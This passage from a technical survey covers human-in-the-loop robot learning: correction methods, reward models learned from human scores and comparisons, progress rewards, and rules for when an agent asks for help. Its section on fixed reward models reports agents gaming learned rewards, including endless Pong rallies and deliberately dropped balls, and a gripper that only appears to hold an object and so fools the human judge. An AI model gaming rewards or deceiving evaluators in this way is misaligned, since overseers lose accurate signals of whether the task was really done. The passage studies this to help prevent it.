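| Plug in a phone charger | 15.8 | 60.0 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Assemble a stool | 63.3 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Pack a phone into its box | 1.7 | 79.2 | 75.0 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
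| Average | 36.3 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 97.3 | 80.7 |

RECAP raised the average by about five percentage points, and FERT raised it by about 16. On phone packing, RECAP did slightly worse than the policy it started from, though the difference was only five trials out of 120.

These results do not show that FERT's way of learning is better, because the two methods used very different amounts of practice. On phone packing, RECAP received 458 new attempts in addition to the 978 from the correction stage, while the 96 robots running FERT made 9,834 attempts in one day. With eight robots, FERT reached 70.8 per cent, less than RECAP, and with 16 it reached 86.7 per cent. The researchers also simplified RECAP by replacing its broadly pretrained value function with a smaller network for each task and starting from a policy that had never trained with advantage labels. Stopping after one round may have put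 RECAP at a further disadvantage, since Amin and colleagues saw box assembly get worse before it improved.

In the first stage, corrections raised success at phone packing from 1.7 to 79.2 per cent. FERT imitates only successful attempts, so at the original success rate it would have had about one in 60 attempts to learn from. The researchers did not test FERT without the correction stage, so they did not establish how many corrections it needs.

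Collecting corrections on more robots did not always help. On stool assembly, HG-DAgger reached 80.0 per cent success with eight robots but only 63.3 per cent with 16. The researchers suggest that operators may not have been able to watch and intervene enough with 16 robots. With a single robot, HG-DAgger reduced success on the same task from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent, possibly because the policy learned the peculiarities of one robot and one operator.

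FERT still needs people to judge every attempt, reset the scene and watch for danger. During the 96-robot run, the whole fleet stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

### Other tests of RECAP

The value function in RECAP is trained on the same attempts that it later scores, which can make its labels unreliable. If it memorised the attempts and predicted exactly how many steps remained in each, the penalty for taking 50 steps would equal the drop in predicted steps remaining. Every advantage would then be zero, and the labels would depend on small prediction errors. *SimPT* (2026) refined the labels to reduce this problem. In simulation, success rose from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent over 1,400 trials of each version. On a physical robot plugging in an Ethernet cable, it rose from 18 to 24 successes in 25 trials. Both versions trained on the same 1,672 recordings, about half of which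 included corrections, so the gain came from using the data better.

Another possibility is to do without the value function. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the operator pauses the robot when it is close to failing, moves it back to an earlier position and shows it what to do from there. Each correction then comes with the stretch of the robot's own behaviour that it replaced. A method called CFG-DAgger labels the person's stretch positive and the robot's stretch negative. To choose a movement, the policy predicts one with each label and combines them:

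movement = negative prediction + 1.25 × (positive prediction − negative prediction)

If the negative prediction moves the gripper 2 mm and the positive one 4 mm, the robot moves it 4.5 mm, slightly further from the mistake. After training on 200 demonstrations and 450 correction episodes, CFG-DAgger plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70 per cent of 30 trials, compared with 60 per cent for RECAP, a difference of three trials. The data also suited CFG-DAgger, and the researchers had changed RECAP so that its policy did not learn from failed attempts. CFG-DAgger relies even more on the operator's judgement, because it assumes every action the operator replaced was bad.

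These comparisons all used adapted versions of RECAP. RECAP's original code was not available when researchers submitted *RePO-VLA* (2026), so they later tested another group's reproduction of one part of RECAP. Their own method used data from deliberately created slips and other bad positions, while the RECAP data contained more ordinary behaviour. They warn against concluding from the results that either method is better overall.

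RECAP also explores little, relying on random variation in the policy's movements and on people to discover new ways of doing a task. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) sorted demonstrations into six styles of behaviour and told the policy which style to use in each practice attempt. In a simulated test, training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them. They then added the styles to a method that, like RECAP, alternates between collecting attempts and retraining, with people correcting the robot during practice. With only 20 practice attempts per task in each round, average success on four physical tasks rose by 6.25 percentage points. They tested each policy in 20 trials per task, so this is about one extra success per task.

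## Learning the reward itself from human judgements

RECAP and FERT still need someone to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. That is easy for plugging in a cable but not for a backflip, which may be clean, clumsy or half-finished. It is also hard to write a reward formula for a backflip, although most people can recognise a good backflip. For such tasks, human judgements can replace the built-in reward. RL may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could judge, so designers usually train a network, called a reward model, to predict the judgements and supply the agent's rewards.

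### Scoring behaviour as it happens

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people watch an agent and press one key to approve of its behaviour and another to disapprove. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's score for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

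TAMER does not add up future scores as RL does, because a good trainer has already considered where an action leads. The score is therefore a direct judgement of that action, which removes most of the credit-assignment problem. The agent usually needs no random exploration either, because repeated disapproval lowers an action's predicted score until another action's is higher.

Timing is the remaining difficulty, because people take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in a fast task the agent has already started another action by then. TAMER therefore divides each score among recent actions, according to how likely the person was to be judging each one. In one test, a simulated car that had to rock its way out of a valley chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press was equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. An action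 that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the press would get 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent, of the credit.

Nine people trained agents to play *Tetris* by giving them feedback. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game, while most algorithms that learned from the game's own reward had learned almost nothing at that point. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. After 3,000 games, the best algorithm without a trainer was clearing 586,103 lines per game.

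*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents that see only the screen. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game *Bowling*, giving about 1,000 scores. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. Standard RL algorithms do not learn the game well even in 50 to 100 million steps, probably because its rewards are sparse. The trainers often waited two to four seconds after the throw to see how many pins fell, so spreading credit evenly over about four seconds worked better than concentrating it on the last second. Warnell and colleagues tested only *Bowling*, which has just four actions.

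A score doesn't show the agent what it should have done instead. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used hints such as "more to the left". The researchers trained a network to predict the hints and used it to adjust the agent's actions in every second practice episode, while the agent learned from the task's sparse reward. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints reduced the training needed by about a third, and the same gain took five times as many scores. In a navigation task where RL alone was ineffective, 350 to 500 hints were enough, but almost ten times as many scores were needed. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels, probably because heading straight for the goal worked well and was easy to copy. A program gave the hints in these tests, but the researchers also trained a navigation policy with human hints and ran it on a real walking robot.

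TAMER requires a person to watch in real time the whole time the agent is learning, so it is practical only if learning takes minutes. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same behaviour would earn a lower score later.

### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare two pieces of behaviour more consistently than they score one. In their method, three processes run at the same time:

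1. The agent practises, and an ordinary RL algorithm trains its policy to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or says that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the agent.

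The reward model learns to give each step a reward, although the person judges only whole clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted probability P that the person chooses the first is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The loss is −log P for the clip the person chose, which is 0.31 for the first clip and 1.31 for the second. Training reduces the loss by raising the predicted rewards in the chosen clip relative to those in the other.

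People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. If the sums differed by 10, one such mistake would add 10 to the loss and could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. The loss from a single answer then cannot exceed 3.0.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning a reward from human comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent. With 700 comparisons per task, the agent did nearly as well as RL with the true reward. On seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each, it learned a good deal in most games but often fell short of RL with the true reward. People took three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about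 $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same run.

The researchers also used the method for a task without a built-in reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame. Judging single frames would have required many more comparisons, because people need a moment to understand any scene. The team chose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length.

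### Rewards for partial progress

A reward model can be more helpful to an agent than the true reward. Suppose a person compares two clips from the cliff walk. In the first, the agent moves from position 5 to position 8, and in the second, it falls at position 6. The person prefers the first clip, so training raises the predicted rewards for the safe steps in it. After enough such comparisons, every safe step the agent has tried earns a reward, so the agent can improve long before it reaches the end.

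Something similar happened in the driving game *Enduro*, where random exploration rarely gets the car past others. People favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their judgements outscored the same kind of RL algorithm trained on the true reward. Unlike potential-based reward shaping, a reward learned from comparisons isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy the same, so if people favour the wrong kind of progress, the agent learns the wrong task.

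Comparisons are also less useful when the clips don differ in ways that matter to the person judging them. If an agent never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a person who cares only about treasure will judge nearly every pair of clips equal. The loss for a tie is smallest when the predicted rewards for the two clips add up to the same total, so a reward model trained mostly on ties learns to reward everything alike. The agent then has no reason to go anywhere new, and its next clips are just as uninformative. A demonstration can break this cycle by taking the agent to places where its clips differ in ways the person cares about.

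### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this combination on nine games. They hid the score from the agent and trained its policy with DQfD, the method that keeps demonstrations permanently in the replay buffer, but used a reward model in place of the game's reward. The procedure was:

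1. Train a first policy on between three and nine recorded games by an expert player.
2. Let it play, and collect 500 comparisons of random clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some runs, pair each of these clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically label the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons at no human cost.
4. Train the reward model, then train the policy on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards.
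5. Repeat 500 times: practise for 100,000 steps, collect more comparisons, and update the reward model.

A full run had 50 million steps of practice and 6,800 comparisons. Other runs had 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher game score. This allowed many repetitions, but it removed human error and human opinions about how to play.

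The table shows approximate scores. The two middle columns are for 6,800 comparisons made by the program, and the combined runs include the automatic labels.

| Game | Average demonstration | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons | DQfD with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
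| *Hero* | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the most difference in the first four games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, comparisons alone achieved nothing. In *Hero*, extra comparisons helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations with about 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, was enough to improve results significantly.

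Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours and 3,400 take about four and a half. The demonstrations of *Montezuma's Revenge* lasted only 20 minutes.

Demonstrations and comparisons could also hurt performance. In *Enduro*, demonstrations lowered the score because the expert played poorly and the agent kept imitating them. Phasing out the imitation loss fixed this but made the agent worse at *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where it still needed the demonstrations. In *Private Eye*, comparisons made a policy learned by imitation much worse unless the run included the automatic labels, probably because most pairs of clips in this game contain no reward, so the reward model learns little about what makes the demonstrations good. In the other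 eight games, adding comparisons improved on imitation alone, and in six of them even the smallest number of comparisons was enough.

Comparisons also reveal little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 and to one worth 100 in exactly the same way. This may have contributed to the low score in *Seaquest*, where the agent kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface, which earns far more. (Ibarz and colleagues also blame the way they hid the end of each game, which made drowning too cheap.)

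### Human opinions and labelling mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with human contractors making the comparisons instead of the program. Scores were similar in most games and better in *Beamrider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The contractors had tried to encourage good habits. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised dying, although the game does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart.

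The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. But rewarding partial progress helped in Christiano and colleagues' *Enduro* test. A person judging two-second clips can easily reward behaviour that looks like progress but leads nowhere, whereas a demonstration shows the whole route.

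The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues isolated the effect of mistakes by making the program give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10 per cent had little effect in most games but greatly lowered the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps because so few of its comparisons are informative.

### How agents exploit a fixed reward model

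A reward model is accurate only for behaviour like that in its training clips. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded.

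Such loopholes can arise even in a model that is right on average. The learned rewards generally matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If the model gives the reward slightly too early, for example, an agent can collect it repeatedly without finishing the action that should have earned it.

Christiano and colleagues had found a similar problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies.

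Researchers in both studies addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons during practice. Once an agent starts to exploit an error in the learned reward, the exploit appears in the clips, people mark it as worse, and the next update stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with fixed reward models, though scores sometimes dropped temporarily in normal runs, especially with noisy labels. This fails if the behaviour also fools the person, as when a gripper hovers in front of an object and appears on camera to be holding it.

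### Progress rewards for robots

Many recent robotics projects train a reward model to estimate how much of a task is complete, since an increase in that estimate can serve as a reward at every step. The easiest training label is elapsed time, so frame 300 of a 1,000-frame demonstration counts as 30 per cent complete. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed why this fails for long tasks. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

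Their solution was to have people mark where each subtask begins and ends. The label for a frame is then

progress = average share of the earlier subtasks + average share of this subtask × fraction of this subtask completed

Suppose flattening takes half of an average recording and the first fold takes a fifth. A frame halfway through that fold gets 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, however long the flattening took in that recording. When training a policy by imitation, the researchers used the resulting model to give more weight to recorded actions that led to progress. The policy folded a flattened T-shirt in 83 per cent of trials and a crumpled one in 67 per cent, compared with 8 and 0 per cent for plain cloning. This shows that the progress estimates can distinguish good actions from bad ones, but not that they would stay accurate if an agent were trained to maximise them.

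Failed attempts are harder to label, because it is unclear how much progress a robot has made after dropping a cup. Comparisons help because a failure is worse than a success, whatever its exact score. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, using progress labels based on elapsed time for successful demonstrations and comparisons for the rest. They built the comparisons automatically by pairing successes with failures, the right task with the wrong one, and normal video with video partly played backwards. They then tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts.

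They then used the model to train a real robot by RL, starting from a pretrained policy. Success rose from 20 to 85 per cent on one task, in at most 45 minutes, and from 20 to 70 per cent on a task with two stages. With a competing reward model, success reached only 55 and 20 per cent. That model often assigned the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. On two simulated tasks that RL could eventually learn from a sparse reward, a smaller version of Robometer made learning two to four times as efficient. *DenseReward* (2026), which trains its reward model on artificially created failures, also improved a pretrained policy with only about 10 to 20 practice attempts on a real robot.

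General reward models may still need correction for a particular robot or task. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SARM2* that Robometer and another general model scored a robot's own attempts at long tasks too highly. Their own reward model recognises 21 basic actions, such as pouring and pulling, that recur across tasks. After people annotated about 100 of the robot's attempts to adapt the model, the robot practised without further labels. Its success rate rose from 58 to 100 per cent at folding shorts and from 50 to 90 per cent at cleaning a whiteboard.

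A small number of human comparisons can provide the correction instead. Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, worked with a humanoid robot whose pretrained model they could change only by submitting training examples to its developer's fine-tuning service. They first trained a policy on two hours of demonstrations per task, and then proceeded as follows:

1. One expert watched 100 pairs of attempts and chose the better of each, considering smoothness and safety as well as success.
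2. A general-purpose model that can interpret images proposed 12 different sequences of step-by-step rewards for each attempt.
3. The researchers kept one sequence per attempt, choosing the combination whose totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible, and trained a reward model on them.
4. The robot made 100 attempts at each task. The system divided them into short stretches and labelled a stretch positive if its reward was in the top 30 per cent of those that began in a similar-looking situation.
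5. The fine-tuning service trained a new policy on all the labelled stretches, and the robot used the positive label when acting, as in RECAP.

After two rounds, success rose from 93 to 100 per cent at packing a box, from 70 to 98 per cent at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53 to 96 per cent at passing a plate between hands. Imitating only the best 30 per cent of whole attempts worked about as well on the first two tasks but reached only about 84 per cent on the third, which produced many failures. The full method could still learn from the good parts of those failures. Both versions used the same reward model, so the difference between them does not measure the value of the expert's comparisons. The pretrained model also mattered a great deal, since a weaker one improved only from 5 to 30 per cent on the plate task with the same procedure and reward model.

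CLIFT and SARM2 both stop updating the reward model before the main practice begins, and agents in the Atari tests exploited reward models frozen in this way. The robots' measured success rates still rose, so exploitation evidently did not ruin these runs. Both methods keep the policy fairly close to its pretrained behaviour, and CLIFT had only two rounds, so the robots probably had less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model than an agent playing *Hero* for 50 million steps.

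Continuing to correct the reward model is safer when practice runs longer or conditions change. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by converting occasional human interventions into training examples for both the reward model and the policy. Across six tasks, this reduced human effort by 28.0 per cent, and performance fell 47.6 per cent less when conditions changed after training.

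## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

In HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL, the operator has to watch the robot throughout training to know when to take over. With active queries, the agent chooses when to request human input or which situation to ask about. The person can then do other work or look after several robots.

Interruptions have a cost of their own, however. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden on a supervisor as

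burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + average length of a takeover)

Suppose each switch to human control takes up 20 steps' worth of the person's time. Ten takeovers of 5 steps each then take 250 steps' worth of time, while a single takeover of 50 steps takes 70, although the person controls the robot for 50 steps either way. A good rule for asking therefore has to limit how often the agent interrupts as well as how much help it gets.

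### Signs that the agent needs help

Researchers have tried five main triggers for a question.

| Trigger | What the system measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The probability that the policy gives to its preferred action | A policy can give a high probability to a wrong action |
| Disagreement | How much the actions proposed by several separately trained networks differ | The networks may all share the same mistake |
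| Novelty | How far the current state is from the states in the training data | Many unfamiliar states are harmless, and some familiar ones are difficult |
| Predicted failure | The estimated chance of completing the task from here | The estimate is unreliable until the data include enough successes and failures |
| Stalled progress | Whether the return, or the estimated value of the state, has stopped rising | Some tasks involve pauses and temporary setbacks |

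Confidence is the easiest of these to measure. Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, tested a confidence rule on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The policy ran until its confidence fell below an automatically adjusted threshold, and then the system asked an expert for the right action. The policy learned quickly but never became as good as the expert, because its confidence soon exceeded the threshold everywhere and the system stopped asking. Judah and colleagues tried several other ways of adjusting the threshold, but none worked on all four test tasks.

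ThriftyDAgger has the robot ask for help when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It measures novelty by training several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and taking the variance of their actions. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a separate network's estimate of the discounted chance that the robot will reach the goal. Risk matters because a robot can fail in a familiar situation, for instance when it has to put an object on a shelf without disturbing the ones beside it.

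The supervisor sets these thresholds indirectly, by choosing the share of time steps, such as 5 per cent, at which the robot may ask. The system then sets each threshold so that 5 per cent of the states the robot has already visited lie above it. Since either trigger is enough, between 5 and 10 per cent of those states would prompt a request, depending on how many exceed both thresholds.

Once a person has taken over, the robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median for states it has visited. This standard is stricter than the one for asking, so takeovers are longer and less frequent. Discounting makes the measured risk higher when the robot is further from the goal, so the robot may sometimes ask for help when it is far away but not in danger. With γ = 0.99, for example, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps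 has a Q of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and so a risk of 0.63.

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, it raised the participants' performance on the concentration task by 58 per cent and the robots' performance by 80 per cent. When robots could still ask for help during testing, they succeeded in every trial of a simulated task and of a physical cable-routing task. These results describe a robot and a person working together, so they don't show how well the robot would do alone. ThriftyDAgger trains its policy by imitation, without RL.

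### A rule with a threshold and a budget

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, applied the stalled-progress trigger to RL. Their rule, SPARQ, needs a budget of questions and three other settings. Patience is the number of steps without improvement that the system tolerates, the worsening threshold is the drop in performance that it tolerates, and the cooldown is the minimum gap between questions. The procedure at each step is:

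1. Let the policy propose an action, and measure how much progress has changed.
2. Check that the budget is not empty and the cooldown has expired.
3. If so, ask for help if progress has fallen by more than the worsening threshold, or has not improved for as long as the patience setting allows.
4. When the expert answers, carry out the expert's action, take one question off the budget and restart the cooldown.
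5. If there is no question, carry out the policy's own action.
6. Store the step and update the policy by RL, with a small penalty in the reward for each question.

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest setting the patience to between one and two times the length of a typical episode and adjusting the cooldown until the rate of questions matches the budget.

SPARQ was tested on one simulated task, in which a robot arm picks up a cube. A program took the place of the human expert. The results after 50,000 steps were as follows.

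| When the agent asks | Success (%) | Share of the budget used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61 | 0 |
| At every step | 100 | 26.6 |
| At random | 100 | 12.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100 | 13.2 |

SPARQ matched constant feedback with half as many questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the task being so simple that help is useful at almost any time. They report that SPARQ learned more steadily than random asking and spread its questions more evenly, which may be easier on a human operator.

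The test also avoided the main difficulty of sparse rewards, because the agent received extra reward for getting closer to the cube. If the agent were rewarded only for final success and the system measured progress by the return, measured progress would stay at zero until the first success. SPARQ would then ask every time the cooldown expired. A stall can therefore help the system decide when to ask only if it can measure partial progress.

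### Detecting a stall on a real robot

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, measure partial progress with a value function that they train beforehand on successful and failed attempts. A low value alone would be a poor trigger, because a robot often passes through low-value positions while it aligns or regrasps an object. UniIntervene looks at the recent trend instead:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of recent shortfalls

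V is the current value, where 1 means success. The shortfall at each step is the expected increase in value minus the actual increase, and older steps count for less.

Suppose the value should rise by 0.02 per step, and ignore the lower weight on older steps. If the value stays at 0.4 for five steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.10 and the risk is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. The same stall at a value of 0.9 gives a risk of 0.01, so the robot usually gets time to finish a task that is nearly complete.

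When the risk is high enough, UniIntervene runs an automated recovery policy before a person has to act. It searches a store of past takeovers for one that began in a similar situation, and selects a good position that the robot reached later in that attempt. The recovery policy, which Deng and colleagues trained by imitation, then moves the robot towards that position. A human operator takes over when this is not enough.

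In tests with a physical arm and human operators, average success across five tasks was 88 per cent with UniIntervene and 81 per cent with HIL-SERL alone. Each method had only 20 test trials per task, so the difference is seven trials in 100. UniIntervene also cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. This saving in human effort is much clearer than the gain in success, although it came mostly from replacing the person's help with automated help.

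A later test by the same laboratory supports that reading. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniIntervene and HIL-SERL both reached 83.67 per cent success on a slightly different set of tasks. UniIntervene again needed less human control, at 18.84 per cent of steps compared with 54.03 per cent for HIL-SERL.

Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger becomes outdated as the policy improves. Their system uses RL to learn which of three controllers should act next: the policy itself, a program that steers back to a demonstrated path, or a program built from basic actions such as moving and gripping. It receives a small penalty for using either program.

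If the helpers are reliable, the system may keep choosing them and never detect that the policy can now work without them. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly makes the policy work unaided for a short period. The policy passes if it covers enough of the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the unaided period gets longer.

With this method, the success rate rose to 89.67 per cent, and the person controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of steps. Someone still has to supply the demonstrations and set up the helper programs, and a person stays available to take over for safety.

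### Asking before an irreversible mistake

The triggers so far assume that the agent can recover from some mistakes made before it gets help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied the case in which one mistake may be permanent. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. Even if every action is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The agent therefore cannot learn by trying everything, but it can ask a mentor what to do.

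Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An endless version of the cliff walk shows why. The safe button varies without a pattern, so earlier answers don't help the agent choose at the next position. It has to ask at every new position or take a 50 per cent risk of falling.

The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour has a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. One algorithm for such cases asks at a rate that falls towards zero over time, and its regret, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's, also falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule. The agent acts on what it has learned if the current state is close to states it has already asked about, and otherwise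 it asks.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the agent asks.
- The agent can ask before it acts, so the answer comes in time.
- The measure of distance between states reflects what matters for safety. Two camera images of a road may be almost identical although only one contains a patch of ice.
- Matching the mentor is good enough. If the mentor takes risks, the agent may take them too.

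The guarantee also applies to long periods, so it can't be used to predict how many questions a particular robot would need to ask in its first week. The agent in this model never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so the model is relevant to sparse-reward tasks, where the absence of a reward doesn't show whether an action was safe.

### Asking about subgoals first

An agent can also save questions by starting with general ones. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into subgoals. To leave a building, for example, a robot has to go to the lift, take it down and walk out. One policy chooses the next subgoal, and a separate policy for each subgoal chooses the individual actions. The expert helps as follows:

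1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the expert checks whether it succeeded. If it did, the expert does nothing more.
2. If it failed, the expert names the right subgoal at each point where the agent chose one.
3. The expert goes through the attempt in order, for as long as the agent's choices of subgoal were right, and checks whether the agent achieved each one.
4. At the first correct subgoal that the agent failed to achieve, the expert labels the individual actions in that stretch.
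5. The agent retrains on the new labels and tries again.

Suppose an attempt contains ten subgoals of 50 steps each, and the agent chooses the first three correctly but fails to complete the third. The expert checks the whole attempt once, names ten subgoals, checks three of them and labels 50 actions, for a total of 64 judgements. DAgger would ask for the right action at all 500 steps, including hundreds that the agent would not have reached if it had completed the third subgoal.

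Le and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the expert has to label. They assume that the expert's policy for each subgoal is one of a finite number of candidates, and that the agent follows the majority of those not yet ruled out, so each mistake rules out at least half of them. With three subgoals and 1,024 candidates for each, the expert has to label actions in at most 3 × log₂ 1,024, or 30, stretches, however long training lasts, and only the quick checks of whole attempts continue indefinitely.

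A second version, more relevant to sparse rewards, combines subgoals with RL. The expert names only the subgoals, and the agent learns the individual actions by trial and error, with a reward for achieving each subgoal. Suppose a person marks every fifth position on the 20-position cliff as a subgoal. Random presses cover five positions about once in 32 attempts. If one success is enough to learn each of the four stretches, the whole crossing takes about 128 attempts instead of about a million.

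The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that this combination learned *Montezuma's Revenge* with substantially less data than ordinary imitation. The combination works only if the task divides naturally into subgoals that a person can name and each subgoal is short enough for the agent to achieve by exploration.

### An action, a demonstration or a comparison

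An agent can ask a person for the right action in one state, a whole demonstration, or a comparison between two pieces of behaviour.

Questions about single actions can be very efficient. Suppose an expert balancing a pole pushes right whenever the pole leans beyond a certain angle, and left otherwise. If the agent always asks about the middle of the range where that angle could still lie, each answer halves the range, so ten questions reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. Asking about random angles would take on the order of a thousand questions to reach similar precision.

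Judah and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method. It trains a committee of five policies on different random samples of the answers so far and runs them in a simulator to see which states they tend to reach. For each state, it multiplies how often the policies reach similar states by how much they disagree about it, then asks about the state with the highest product. On cart-pole, the method needed 30 to 35 answers to match the expert, while asking about every state along the expert's own path took about 100. Most of their tests used programs as experts, so the results do not show how easily people could answer such questions.

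People may find questions about isolated states awkward. To judge what a moving robot should do next, they often need to see the preceding moments, and on a physical robot someone may have to recreate the situation. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, therefore had the agent request whole demonstrations from particular starting positions. Their method, EARLY, measures uncertainty by the average size of the prediction errors over an attempt:

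u = average of |r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

The system keeps a record of recent attempts. If the latest is among the most uncertain and the budget allows, the agent requests a demonstration from the starting position of the most uncertain attempt on record.

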